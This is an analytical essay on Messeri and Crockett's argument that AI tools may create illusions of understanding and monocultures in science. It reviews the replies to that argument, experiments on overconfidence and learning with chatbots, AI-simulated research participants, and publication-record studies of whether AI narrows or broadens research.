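# Illusions of understanding and monocultures of knowing in AI-driven science

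## What Messeri and Crockett argue

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) at almost every stage of research, from reading the literature to reviewing finished papers. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argued that scientists who trust AI as a partner may come to produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. Much of the discussion of AI's risks concerns mistakes, such as invented references or biases repeated from training data, but this risk would remain even if the tools stopped making them.

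Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist of science and technology at Yale, and M. J. Crockett is a psychologist at Princeton whose laboratory uses machine learning to study public discourse on social media. *Nature* published their paper as a Perspective, a format for argument. Messeri and Crockett read recent publications about what AI might do for research and sorted the proposals into types. They read roughly 100 works, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. The paper reports no new experiment, so its claims about how scientists will respond to AI are inferences, drawn partly from older psychology experiments and partly from the history of science.

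In a Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri explained why she and Crockett wrote the paper. They had begun to see claims that language models could replace human subjects in research, and thought these claims were misguided. They had also helped write a reply to a study claiming that machine learning could predict from a paper's words alone whether its result would replicate.

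### Four visions

Messeri and Crockett call their four types "visions" and capitalize the names to remind readers that people thought them up and that none is inevitable. Summaries often leave out one of the four, the Arbiter.

| Vision | Stage of research | Human limit it promises to overcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Nobody can read all the literature, and readers are biased | A tool that searches and summarizes published papers |
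| Surrogate | Data collection | Data cost too much time or money | A language model that answers a survey in place of people |
| Quant | Data analysis | Datasets are too large or complex for human minds | A model that labels the functions of proteins |
| Arbiter | Peer review | There are too many papers to judge, and reviewers are biased | A model that forecasts which findings will replicate |

All four visions promise faster research and appeal to scientists who want to remove human bias from it. Proponents hope that an Oracle will not cherry-pick studies to support a favoured hypothesis, and that an Arbiter will not favour particular authors. The visions also increase the need for one another. Surrogates produce datasets so large that only a Quant can analyse them, and the extra papers that result require Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to digest them.

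### From trust to monoculture

Messeri and Crockett start with the psychology of the individual scientist and move on to science as a whole. A reader could accept the early steps of their argument and reject the later ones.

Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that no scientist can check everything, so scientists depend on what other people know and must decide whom to believe. They call this reliance on a person or tool as a source of accurate information "epistemic trust", and they think AI is likely to gain it. Experiments they cite found that people trust AI more for tasks that seem objective, that call for deliberation, or where human bias is unwelcome, and that trust rises with workload and difficulty. These conditions are common in research. Proponents also describe AI tools as partners or assistants with superhuman abilities, and the tools tend to give simple, broad, numerical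 answers, which people find satisfying whether or not they have understood anything.

People who rely on others' expertise tend to mistake it for their own, and Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which internet searches and AI help had the same effect. They define an illusion of understanding as a mistaken belief about one's own understanding. The basic case is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which someone believes they can explain a thing more fully than they can.

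Messeri and Crockett extend their argument from individuals to science as a whole through incentives. Cheap, fast or prestigious methods spread, and so do the questions that suit them. As a precedent, they cite social science, where self-report measures became more common than measures of behaviour after online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easy to put online. They expect AI to have a similar effect on a larger scale. They call the result a monoculture, after the practice of growing one crop in a field, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

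A *monoculture of knowing* is the dominance of one way of asking and answering questions. With AI, this would be the quantitative and predictive way, at the expense of questions that depend on context or subjective experience. Adopting tools built by others makes the problem worse. Building a model that estimates people's political ideology, for example, takes dozens or even hundreds of judgements about training data and method, and a team that adopts the finished model sees none of them. This monoculture comes with an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

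A *monoculture of knowers* is the dominance of one standpoint, meaning a socially situated perspective that affects what a person notices, asks and can know. It is paired with the illusion of objectivity, in which scientists think that an Oracle or Arbiter has no standpoint, or that a Surrogate can represent every standpoint. The tools reflect the standpoints of their developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the time when scientists nearly all came from the same social groups. Those scientists took their shared assumptions for a neutral view, and the assumptions became visible only once people from other groups joined.

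A single scientist can have the illusion of explanatory depth without a monoculture. The other two illusions matter because they hide the monocultures. Many new findings make research look broad, so scientists don't look for the questions they have stopped asking.

### What 97% accuracy shows

A drawing in the paper illustrates the illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist asks a Quant to predict a phenomenon, X, and the screen shows an accuracy of 97%. The scientist believes they understand X much better than they do.

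At face value, an accuracy of 97% means that the model's output was right in 97 of every 100 cases that someone checked. But if 97% of patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is just as accurate. If the model does better than such guessing, its inputs must carry information about X, but this doesn't show that any of them causes X.

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin, the statistician Stephen Stigler and the psychologist Frank Keil (2026) illustrate the gap between prediction and understanding with an example from Simon Newcomb. Newcomb remarked in 1886 that quinine consumption rises with fever because people in feverish regions take quinine. A model could predict fever very well from quinine sales, but anyone who restricted quinine to reduce fever would have misunderstood why the two are related.

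Their figures on Canadian families from the 1970s are more unsettling because the overall pattern reverses within Quebec and within the rest of the country. Across Canada, English-speaking families averaged 1.95 children and French-speaking families 1.85. Yet French-speaking families were larger both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). This happened because 85.3% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families in both language groups were smaller, compared with only 6.1% of English-speaking families. A model given only a family's language would correctly predict fewer children for French speakers, but a scientist who concluded that French-speaking families were smaller wherever they lived would be wrong both in Quebec and outside it.

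Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026) argue in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations* that describing data, predicting new data, intervening successfully and building a technology are separate achievements, and that the illusion consists in mistaking one of them for a stronger one. On this view, the 97% figure becomes a problem only when someone offers it as an explanation of why X happens. To learn what causes X, the scientist would have to change an input and see whether X changed, or rule out rival explanations in some other way.

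### Whether better models would help

Messeri and Crockett say that more capable models will not remove these risks and may amplify them. The risks come from how people trust AI tools, and people may trust a tool more as it seems more human.

This claim seems right for explanatory depth. A correct answer from a machine is still not the user's own understanding, and the more often the machine is correct, the less reason the user has to check. The claim is weaker for exploratory breadth. That illusion depends on a gap between the hypotheses AI can test and all possible hypotheses, and more capable models can test more of them. Messeri and Crockett could reply that some questions cannot be quantified, however good the model is. But when Scientific American asked which research AI could not address, Crockett named qualitative research and anything about human thought and behaviour, and said that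 "as of right now" AI cannot think like a human, a limit that may change as models improve.

### Low-risk uses and remedies

Messeri and Crockett do not oppose AI in science. They accept that the risk may be low for routine tasks such as composing emails, and for work within a scientist's own expertise, such as code the scientist could have written given enough time. But they argue that competent users can still contribute to a monoculture, because their productivity helps AI-led work spread.

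Messeri and Crockett first recommend that researchers be clear about which vision of AI they have in mind, since each brings its own risks. They also recommend teams that are diverse in training and background, caution about tools from private companies, and education for young scientists in the philosophy and social study of science. In Scientific American, Crockett added that funders, journals and universities should keep a varied research portfolio and might one day need to protect money for research that AI cannot do. These proposals are sensible, but they work against the incentives that Messeri and Crockett blame for the problem, because a laboratory that declines a faster method bears the disadvantage itself while the benefit goes to the whole field.

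Crockett's 2026 paper in *Daedalus*, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, focuses more on technology companies than the 2024 paper did. Crockett argues that scientists cannot vet a commercial model whose training data are secret, and cannot reliably reproduce a result when engineers keep adjusting the model behind the scenes. Industry money, which matters more as public funding shrinks, draws researchers towards questions that suit automated tools and technology companies. Crockett sees a risk to scientists' epistemic agency, roughly their control over their own judgement.

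The remedies are more concrete than in 2024. Crockett wants tools for specific scientific tasks instead of general-purpose systems, open-source models with transparent documentation, continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic work, stricter disclosure of conflicts of interest, and more research independent of industry. Open models would help with secrecy and instability, but less with the illusion of objectivity, since an open model trained on the same text can reflect the same standpoint. Crockett also maintains that today's insights will not go out of date, because technology tends to reproduce old dilemmas in new forms. That is plausible for the points about money and secrecy but less so for the experiments on trust, and the 2024 paper listed as an open question whether such studies go out of date.

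### Whether the illusions are new

Messeri and Crockett concede that explanatory illusions and the debate over prediction and explanation both predate AI. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski had already argued, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, that scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. Messeri and Crockett also grant that any new technique can create a monoculture when scientists rush to exploit it. In their view, AI is different because scientists propose to use it in every discipline and at every stage of research, and to admit it to the research team as a superhuman colleague.

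Shiffrin and colleagues go further, arguing that illusions of understanding are inevitable in a world of nearly infinite complexity. Much of their essay shows how easily experts go wrong about linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cite Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable but gave an explanation that would have failed on slight variants of the problem. They conclude that, given how well science has done, it is reasonable and perhaps necessary to rely on algorithms that scientists do not understand very well. They still expect the illusions to grow as AI makes answers easier to get. But if everybody has these illusions anyway, the case against AI depends on how much worse it makes them, which a Perspective article cannot measure.

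The essay drew several replies. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, objects that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion, since every explanation is incomplete. Heck would reserve the word for cases such as scientists ignoring contrary evidence or not knowing how limited their explanations are. Heck recommends treating every theory as provisional and trying to disprove it, using mathematical models precise enough to be proved wrong and preregistration (recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data). Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, complain that Shiffrin and colleagues never distinguish having an illusion from simply being wrong.

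The criticisms in this exchange mostly don't apply to the 2024 paper, because it defines illusions of understanding more narrowly. Scientists have such an illusion if they overestimate their ability to explain a theory, even when the theory is true. A scientist who tentatively holds a false theory is wrong but has no illusion.

Heck's remedy works better for some of the illusions than for others. A 97% model can pass every predictive test, but Heck also asks for tests under new conditions and for experiments in which a manipulation should change only one part of a model. These could well reveal that a scientist has mistaken prediction for cause. The illusion of exploratory breadth is harder to detect because these tests can't assess hypotheses that nobody thinks to test. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026) may offer better advice for this problem in *Don’t forget the world outside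 the lab*. They recommend interdisciplinary work on applied problems because it exposes researchers to other theoretical perspectives, which is close to Messeri and Crockett's own call for diverse teams.

Some researchers already try to work provisionally with AI. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks, has only one section written entirely by humans. In that section, the researchers cite the 2024 argument and say they inspected theorem statements, experimental logs and claims of novelty by hand, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims that rested on incomplete evidence. Checks like these can catch overclaiming in a manuscript, but they don't establish whether the researchers understand the theorems as well as they think they do.

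In another reply, *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, Devezer and Buzbas (2026) accuse Shiffrin and colleagues of mistaking individual limitations for failures of the whole system. The same objection would apply to Messeri and Crockett if their argument about AI rested only on psychology, because reviewers and rivals can catch what one scientist misses. They have to answer that in a monoculture the reviewers and rivals miss it too, so their wider argument depends on science actually becoming less diverse. Cruz (2026), in a further reply, *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, distinguishes inevitable illusions from avoidable ones and thinks language models add to the avoidable ones. Cruz points out that a calculator follows rules anyone can look up, whereas a language model gives plausible answers from sources the user cannot trace. Cruz also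 claims that such models cannot think, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs they now produce, but the point about calculators doesn't depend on that claim.

### Whether prediction can be enough

Some scientists would not object to the 97% drawing, because they think a model that works doesn't need an explanation. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) offer a reasonable version of this view in *What Understanding Is For*. Drawing on research into reading comprehension, they argue that understanding has no single scale of depth and that we should ask whether it is adequate for its purpose. A hospital may need only the 97% to decide how many beds to prepare, but to prevent the illness, it needs to know what would happen if it changed something.

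Engineering offers a partial precedent for prediction without explanation. According to Shiffrin and colleagues, the mathematical models behind aircraft wings work quite well, although their developers admit that they cannot fully explain them. Manufacturers still test the wings in wind tunnels. Relying on unexplained predictions seems tolerable where such tests are available and conditions stay much the same. Messeri and Crockett's stronger point is that when a field accumulates many predictive models that nobody can interpret, errors become hard to trace or even notice. An explanation is useful partly because it helps people work out where to look when a prediction fails.

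AI might also add to understanding. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats understanding as a kind of skill, which scientists can increase by working with AI as a tool or collaborator. This does not refute Messeri and Crockett's 2024 paper, which claims only that some uses of AI risk creating illusions of understanding. But it suggests that a test of their argument should measure what scientists can do after using AI, as well as how they rate their own understanding. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming* raises the question of whether scientific institutions aim only to collect facts or also to cultivate a community of people who know things. If they also aim to cultivate that community, prediction is not enough, however accurate it becomes.

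### Standpoints and diversity

The passages on knowers draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people in some social positions may be better placed to know certain things than people outside them. Philosophers dispute the theory, but most of the argument in these passages doesn't require any social position to have privileged access to the truth. A tool carries its makers' choices because somebody chose the training data. The claim that varied groups search better is supported by a formal result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. On sufficiently difficult problems, a group with different methods can be expected to outperform a group of experts, because one member can make progress where another is stuck.

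The theory matters more for the claim that demographic diversity improves knowledge as such, though Messeri and Crockett also cite data for it. Scientists' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender, which bears directly on the range of topics science covers. They also report that teams with more ethnic and gender diversity produce papers with more citations. This second finding is awkward for them because they note elsewhere that papers using AI tools also get more citations, but treat that as a reason to expect AI to spread. It is not obvious why more citations would be evidence of better science when teams are diverse but not when scientists use AI.

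Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, accept the value of diversity and base an objection on it. They argue that homogenization comes from the habit of building and using single models, and that teams of different AI models would avoid it. They propose varying the randomness of the models' output, the perspective each model is told to adopt, and the underlying data and architecture, and rewarding models for diverging. Their argument depends mostly on varying the data and architecture. They warn that a model criticizing its own work will generally keep the same blind spots, so it is odd that they also expect large benefits from giving one model several personas.

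If teams of varied AI models work, they would weaken the claim that AI must narrow the range of ideas. They would do less to counter the monoculture of knowing, because they could search far more widely among the questions AI can address and still leave interviews and fieldwork as neglected as before.

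## Experiments on overrated understanding and on AI stand-ins for people

Messeri and Crockett based their claims about individual scientists largely on older experiments with members of the public, many of which involved no AI. Researchers have since begun to have people use a chatbot, ask them how well they think they did, and compare their answers with their test scores. The results are mixed. An illusion of understanding means misjudging how much one has learned, which is a separate problem from learning less.

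### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the standard test for the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

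People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This difference suggests that they weren't simply losing confidence whenever a researcher questioned them. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may use a zipper every day without ever having to explain what holds its teeth together.

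The method is also a partial remedy, because trying to explain lowers the rating. The scientist with the 97% model could try this by writing out how each input affects X.

### Borrowed understanding

People know something about familiar objects such as zippers. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, invented phenomena that participants could not already know about, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. They described the phenomenon briefly, without explaining it, and said either that scientists understood it or that they didn't. Since neither version explained anything, a higher rating of one's own understanding in one of them could not reflect real understanding.

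The effect was consistent but small. In the first experiment in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their understanding at 2.42 out of 7 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when scientists did not. In the fourth, which had 257 people and an explicit reminder that a description is not an explanation, the ratings were 2.10 and 1.90. Most participants knew they didn't understand helium rain, but they felt slightly less ignorant when scientists understood it. An experiment with 244 people counted against two other explanations: that participants felt social pressure to claim understanding, or that they were rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, tested the effect in China and got the result they had predicted.

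The second experiment, with 106 people, is the most relevant to AI. Some participants learned that scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep the explanation secret. They rated their own understanding at 1.77 on average, compared with 1.93 when the scientists were free to share and 1.63 when the scientists did not understand it. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge raises our sense of understanding only when we seem to have access to it. If the same holds for machines, a Quant that nobody can interpret should do little to make its users feel wiser by this route, which fits slightly poorly with the 97% drawing. A chatbot that will explain anything on request is more worrying, because its users seem to have access to what it knows.

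Internet search offers the same kind of access. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments and found that people who search online come to count information on the internet as their own knowledge. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) had some people search for explanations and others read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain more highly, so learning from what they found can't fully account for their confidence. This makes the effect of chatbots harder to predict, because if the act of searching inflates confidence, a tool that gives the explanation directly might inflate it less.

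### Guessing a score after using ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. Afterwards they guessed how many problems they had solved, how many ChatGPT would have solved alone, and how many they would have solved without it.

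| Who solves the problems | Participants' average guess (out of 20) | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without AI | 11.61 | 9.45 (3,543 other people, in an earlier study) |

People did better with ChatGPT than the earlier group did without it, and they overrated their score by about three and a half points. Their confidence was a poor guide to which answers to check, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones on a scale of 0 to 100.

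The other two rows of the table suggest that much of the error may have come from trusting ChatGPT to be better at these problems than it was, rather than from people mistaking its ability for their own. Participants recognized its help, since they thought they would have scored about five points lower without it. But they overrated ChatGPT by about four points, slightly more than they overrated themselves. This is closer to another illusion on Shiffrin and colleagues' list, in which people admit that their own understanding is partial but assume that the best experts understand fully.

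On this reading, a better model would eliminate the error. If the chatbot solved nearly every problem, a guess of 16.50 would be too low. But users who copied its answers would understand the logic no better than before, so a guess about a joint score is weak evidence about understanding.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI. They promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so carelessness probably didn't cause the pattern. But people often overrate themselves without AI too, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the error.

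### Learning less without noticing

Researchers measure what people retain by letting them study with AI and then testing them without it. Cruz argues that language models increase illusions of understanding, partly by citing studies of this general kind in which people who relied on the models learned less. But learning less is not in itself evidence of an illusion, because students may know that they learned less.

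Bastani and colleagues tested ChatGPT in an experiment in Turkish high schools. Fernandes and colleagues report that it improved students' mathematics by 48% while they had it, but that these students then did 17% worse in exams than a control group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not recognize the decline.

Maier and colleagues looked for a way to protect learning without restricting AI. They had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most with an AI assistant, and then take a test unaided. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave full solutions only on request.

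Some participants also saw feedback between problems on how heavily they had relied on the assistant and what that meant for their skills. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of success on the test by about 50%. Offering more points for working with less help had no detectable effect on either outcome. The feedback improved skill, but people can do better on a test without becoming better judges of their own understanding.

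AI can also increase learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to be allowed or forbidden to use AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI. Most students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. The 9% who had it do the work for them handed in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later, though they were only a handful of students.

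Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who were allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who were not guessed too high. Experience with AI may have corrected the inflated belief. Still, a student can correctly judge AI's effect on a short multiple-choice test and be wrong about how well they could explain carbon capture.

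Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied understanding itself by having 85 participants complete two learning tasks with either a standard chatbot or versions designed to make them think harder. People using the standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but showed the lowest measured learning. Guided hints produced the largest gains. A more demanding mode, which the researchers call future-self explanations, brought perceived and actual understanding closest together. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what Messeri and Crockett describe. But it compares one way of using AI with another, so it can't show that people who study with a chatbot overestimate their understanding more than people who study with a book.

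These results may differ largely because people used the assistant in different ways. The Turkish students had unrestricted ChatGPT, and Eleftheriou and colleagues' worst results came from an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes's students also had ordinary ChatGPT, but mostly chose to use it as a tutor. Maier and colleagues' participants did better on the test when feedback had made them think about how much help they were asking for. These findings are not evidence that AI help always produces an illusion.

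### Whether expertise protects

None of these experiments tested working scientists using AI in their own field. Most participants were students or members of the public. This is a serious gap in the evidence for an argument about science, because scientists can check an answer against far more knowledge.

Some studies of other professionals come closer. In their review of earlier work, Contractor and Reyes report Shen and Tamkin's finding that software developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help did much worse on a later test without it. They also describe a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that experienced endoscopists found fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, when they worked without AI after months of using it. Expertise seems to have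 helped the lawyers but not protected the endoscopists. These findings are about skill, though, and don't show whether the professionals knew how their own skills had changed.

*The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016), a study that didn't involve AI, found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain things in general, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to what they had studied most. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not noticing how much detail they have forgotten. The finding weakens Messeri and Crockett's suggestion that AI is low-risk for work a scientist could have done unaided, because scientists may be poor judges of what they could still do unaided. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to help people judge themselves much either, since people with more technical knowledge of AI overrated their scores slightly more in Fernandes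 and colleagues' first study.

Unlike most experimental participants, scientists have to explain their work to reviewers, students and sceptical audiences. This helps guard against overrating their understanding, since explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. It probably protects scientists only as long as they write the explanations themselves.

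### Simulated participants

The illusion of objectivity is about whose viewpoint a tool reflects. Surrogates are useful for testing it because researchers can compare a simulated person's answers with a real person's.

Crockett and Messeri's *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* addresses a problem that predates AI. Cognitive scientists often draw conclusions about people in general from studies of Western, educated and fairly rich participants doing tasks with little connection to everyday life. Proponents of Surrogates hope to use simulation to study populations and settings they cannot easily reach. Crockett and Messeri warn that simulation could instead entrench the practices that made the field narrow and leave researchers with an "illusion of generalizability", the mistaken belief that their findings apply more widely than they do.

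A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls Crockett and Messeri's critique "correct but incomplete". It argues that they conflate models that replace participants with models that make it easier to study a wider range of real people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, some marginalized communities resist the usual recruitment methods, and historical populations cannot be reached. Language models could lower these barriers if researchers check the results against humans.

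The distinction is useful, but the charge of conflation seems a little unfair, because the paper is about simulated participants, on which the two sides largely agree. The reply's safeguard also works better for some of its examples than for others. Researchers who use a model to make a cross-cultural study cheaper can check its output with people from each culture, but for people who died centuries ago, they can only compare it with whatever records those people left.

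Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a favourable result for simulating people with AI in 2024. Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, cites their AI agents as reproducing human answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, at a rate of 85%. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, meaning that the agents predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves repeated them two weeks later. Park and colleagues also reported smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than with agents given only a demographic description.

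Otmani objects that such performance depends on the simulated people belonging to the best-documented populations. The objection is stronger against a model given only someone's age, race and income than against these agents, because Park's team built them from two-hour interviews with each of roughly 1,000 people. But the need for interviews also limits how much the result supports using Surrogates, because anyone simulating a neglected group this way must first find its members and talk to them at length, which is the expensive part of studying them.

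An overall figure can also hide a group for whom the simulation fails. If agents scored 90% for nine-tenths of a sample and 40% for the remaining tenth, the average would still be 85%. A researcher who saw only the average might think the agents represented everyone fairly well, which would be the illusion of objectivity. The illusion arises only if somebody believes that the biased simulation is representative. Experimenters could test for it directly by asking researchers to predict how closely a Surrogate matches each group and then showing them the errors, much as Fernandes and colleagues compared guesses with scores.

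*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) contrasts trustful researchers, who accept a simulation if its output matches human behaviour, with distrustful ones, who also want evidence that the model's internal processes resemble those of a mind. Flórez Sánchez thinks both attitudes lead to better methods, and concludes that language models are useful for exploration but need to be combined with other methods. Efforts to improve accuracy have also shown that simulations are not always as quick and cheap as researchers first expected.

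The trustful position is reasonable for a population that researchers have already studied, because they can check how well the simulation has done before. It is much weaker for the populations that Crockett and Messeri worry about. A Surrogate would be more useful for a group with less data, but its accuracy would also be harder to check.

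## What publication records show about the breadth of research

Messeri and Crockett's wider claim is that AI narrows the range of questions scientists ask. Publication records can help test this claim, which experiments on individuals can't settle, because they show what millions of scientists chose to study. Analyses of these records seem to contradict one another, largely because researchers have compared different things and measured breadth in different ways.

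### The evidence for narrowing

The main evidence for narrowing comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify research that used AI from a paper's title and abstract. The model classified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as AI-augmented, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

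Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. This fits Messeri and Crockett's expectation that incentives will spread AI methods, but AI may not have caused all of the advantage. In the career data, Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published an AI paper, which prolific scientists have more chances to do. However, the advantage in papers and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

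As a group, though, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Their "knowledge extent", which measures how widely a set of papers is spread, was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

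Hao and colleagues examined why scientists use AI more on some topics than on others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. They worry that science will drift away from questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. If scientists didn't notice this drift, they would have the illusion of exploratory breadth.

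### How knowledge extent works

Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a set of *n* papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they found the centre, c, by averaging the positions. The knowledge extent (KE) is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

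KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

If the space had only two dimensions and four papers lay at (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2), their centre would be (1,1). Each paper would be 1.41 from it, so the knowledge extent would be 1.41. If only the last paper moved, to (6,6), the centre would shift to (2,2) and the extent would rise to 5.66, so a single outlier can determine the extent.

Hao and colleagues took 1,000 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group and compared the medians. This makes the groups equal in size and protects against a single outlier, but not against a small number of them. If one paper in every thousand were far from the rest, about 63% of the samples would contain at least one such paper, which is enough to determine the median. However, the AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which reflects how evenly papers are spread over the whole space, so the result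 doesn't depend on outliers alone.

The 4.63% is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that scientists have abandoned 4.63% of their topics.

### What the comparison leaves open

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Papers that share a technique will often cover less ground than papers that use every other technique. The same might be true of papers that use electron microscopes, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had narrowed science. If scientists kept all their old projects and added AI projects in data-rich areas, the AI papers would be narrower than the rest, but no research would have been lost. For science to narrow, AI work has to displace other work. The career rewards make this plausible, since young scientists may follow them, but the comparison doesn't measure displacement.

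An employee of Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, has objected that shared vocabulary may make AI papers appear similar. The classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts contain terms such as "neural network", and the measure of breadth uses the same text. A paper on skin cancer and a paper on satellite images might therefore look more alike than their subjects are. The entropy measure has the same weakness. Researchers could test the objection by deleting the AI terms from the abstracts and measuring again. The employee has an obvious interest, though James Evans, one of the study's authors, also has a commercial affiliation with Google. The paper states that Google had no role in the study.

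Hao and colleagues define AI broadly. The methods they found most often include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older than today's language models, and the top fifteen include logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. Large language models also rank among the most common methods, and early results from the period since 2023 look similar. But most of the evidence concerns data-analysis tools, or Quants, and much less of it concerns Oracles or Surrogates. The classifier also misses scientists who use a chatbot without mentioning it in the abstract.

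Two of the citation findings may point towards breadth. An AI paper and the papers that cite it cover a 3.46% wider range of research than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it. We would expect this if AI papers often supply tools that people in many areas can use. That might also explain why papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another less, since a geologist and a dermatologist who use the same image classifier have little reason to read each other's work.

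Hao and colleagues prefer a less favourable explanation, in which crowds of researchers work on the same popular problems without noticing one another. They point out that, among papers that cite the same source, the most similar pairs that don't cite each other are 76.51% closer together than the most similar pairs that do. This suggests some duplicated work. However, their sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and a larger set is more likely to include a very close match by chance.

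The paper acknowledges that it "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between adopting AI and scientific impact. Its abstract is less careful and says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied.

### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

The best evidence that AI can broaden research comes from AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available almost overnight in July 2021. Because the change was sudden, researchers can compare work on particular proteins before and after it.

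Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the proteins without a structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to the others. Most other changes in biology should have affected both kinds of protein, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between AI papers and all other papers. Some researchers may have moved away from well-studied proteins, but that would still have spread attention more evenly. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had also shifted toward the proteins that had lacked a structure.

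Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also treated the release as a natural experiment. They respond to the worry that AI confines scientists to well-established areas by presenting their results as evidence that it can redirect a field's attention.

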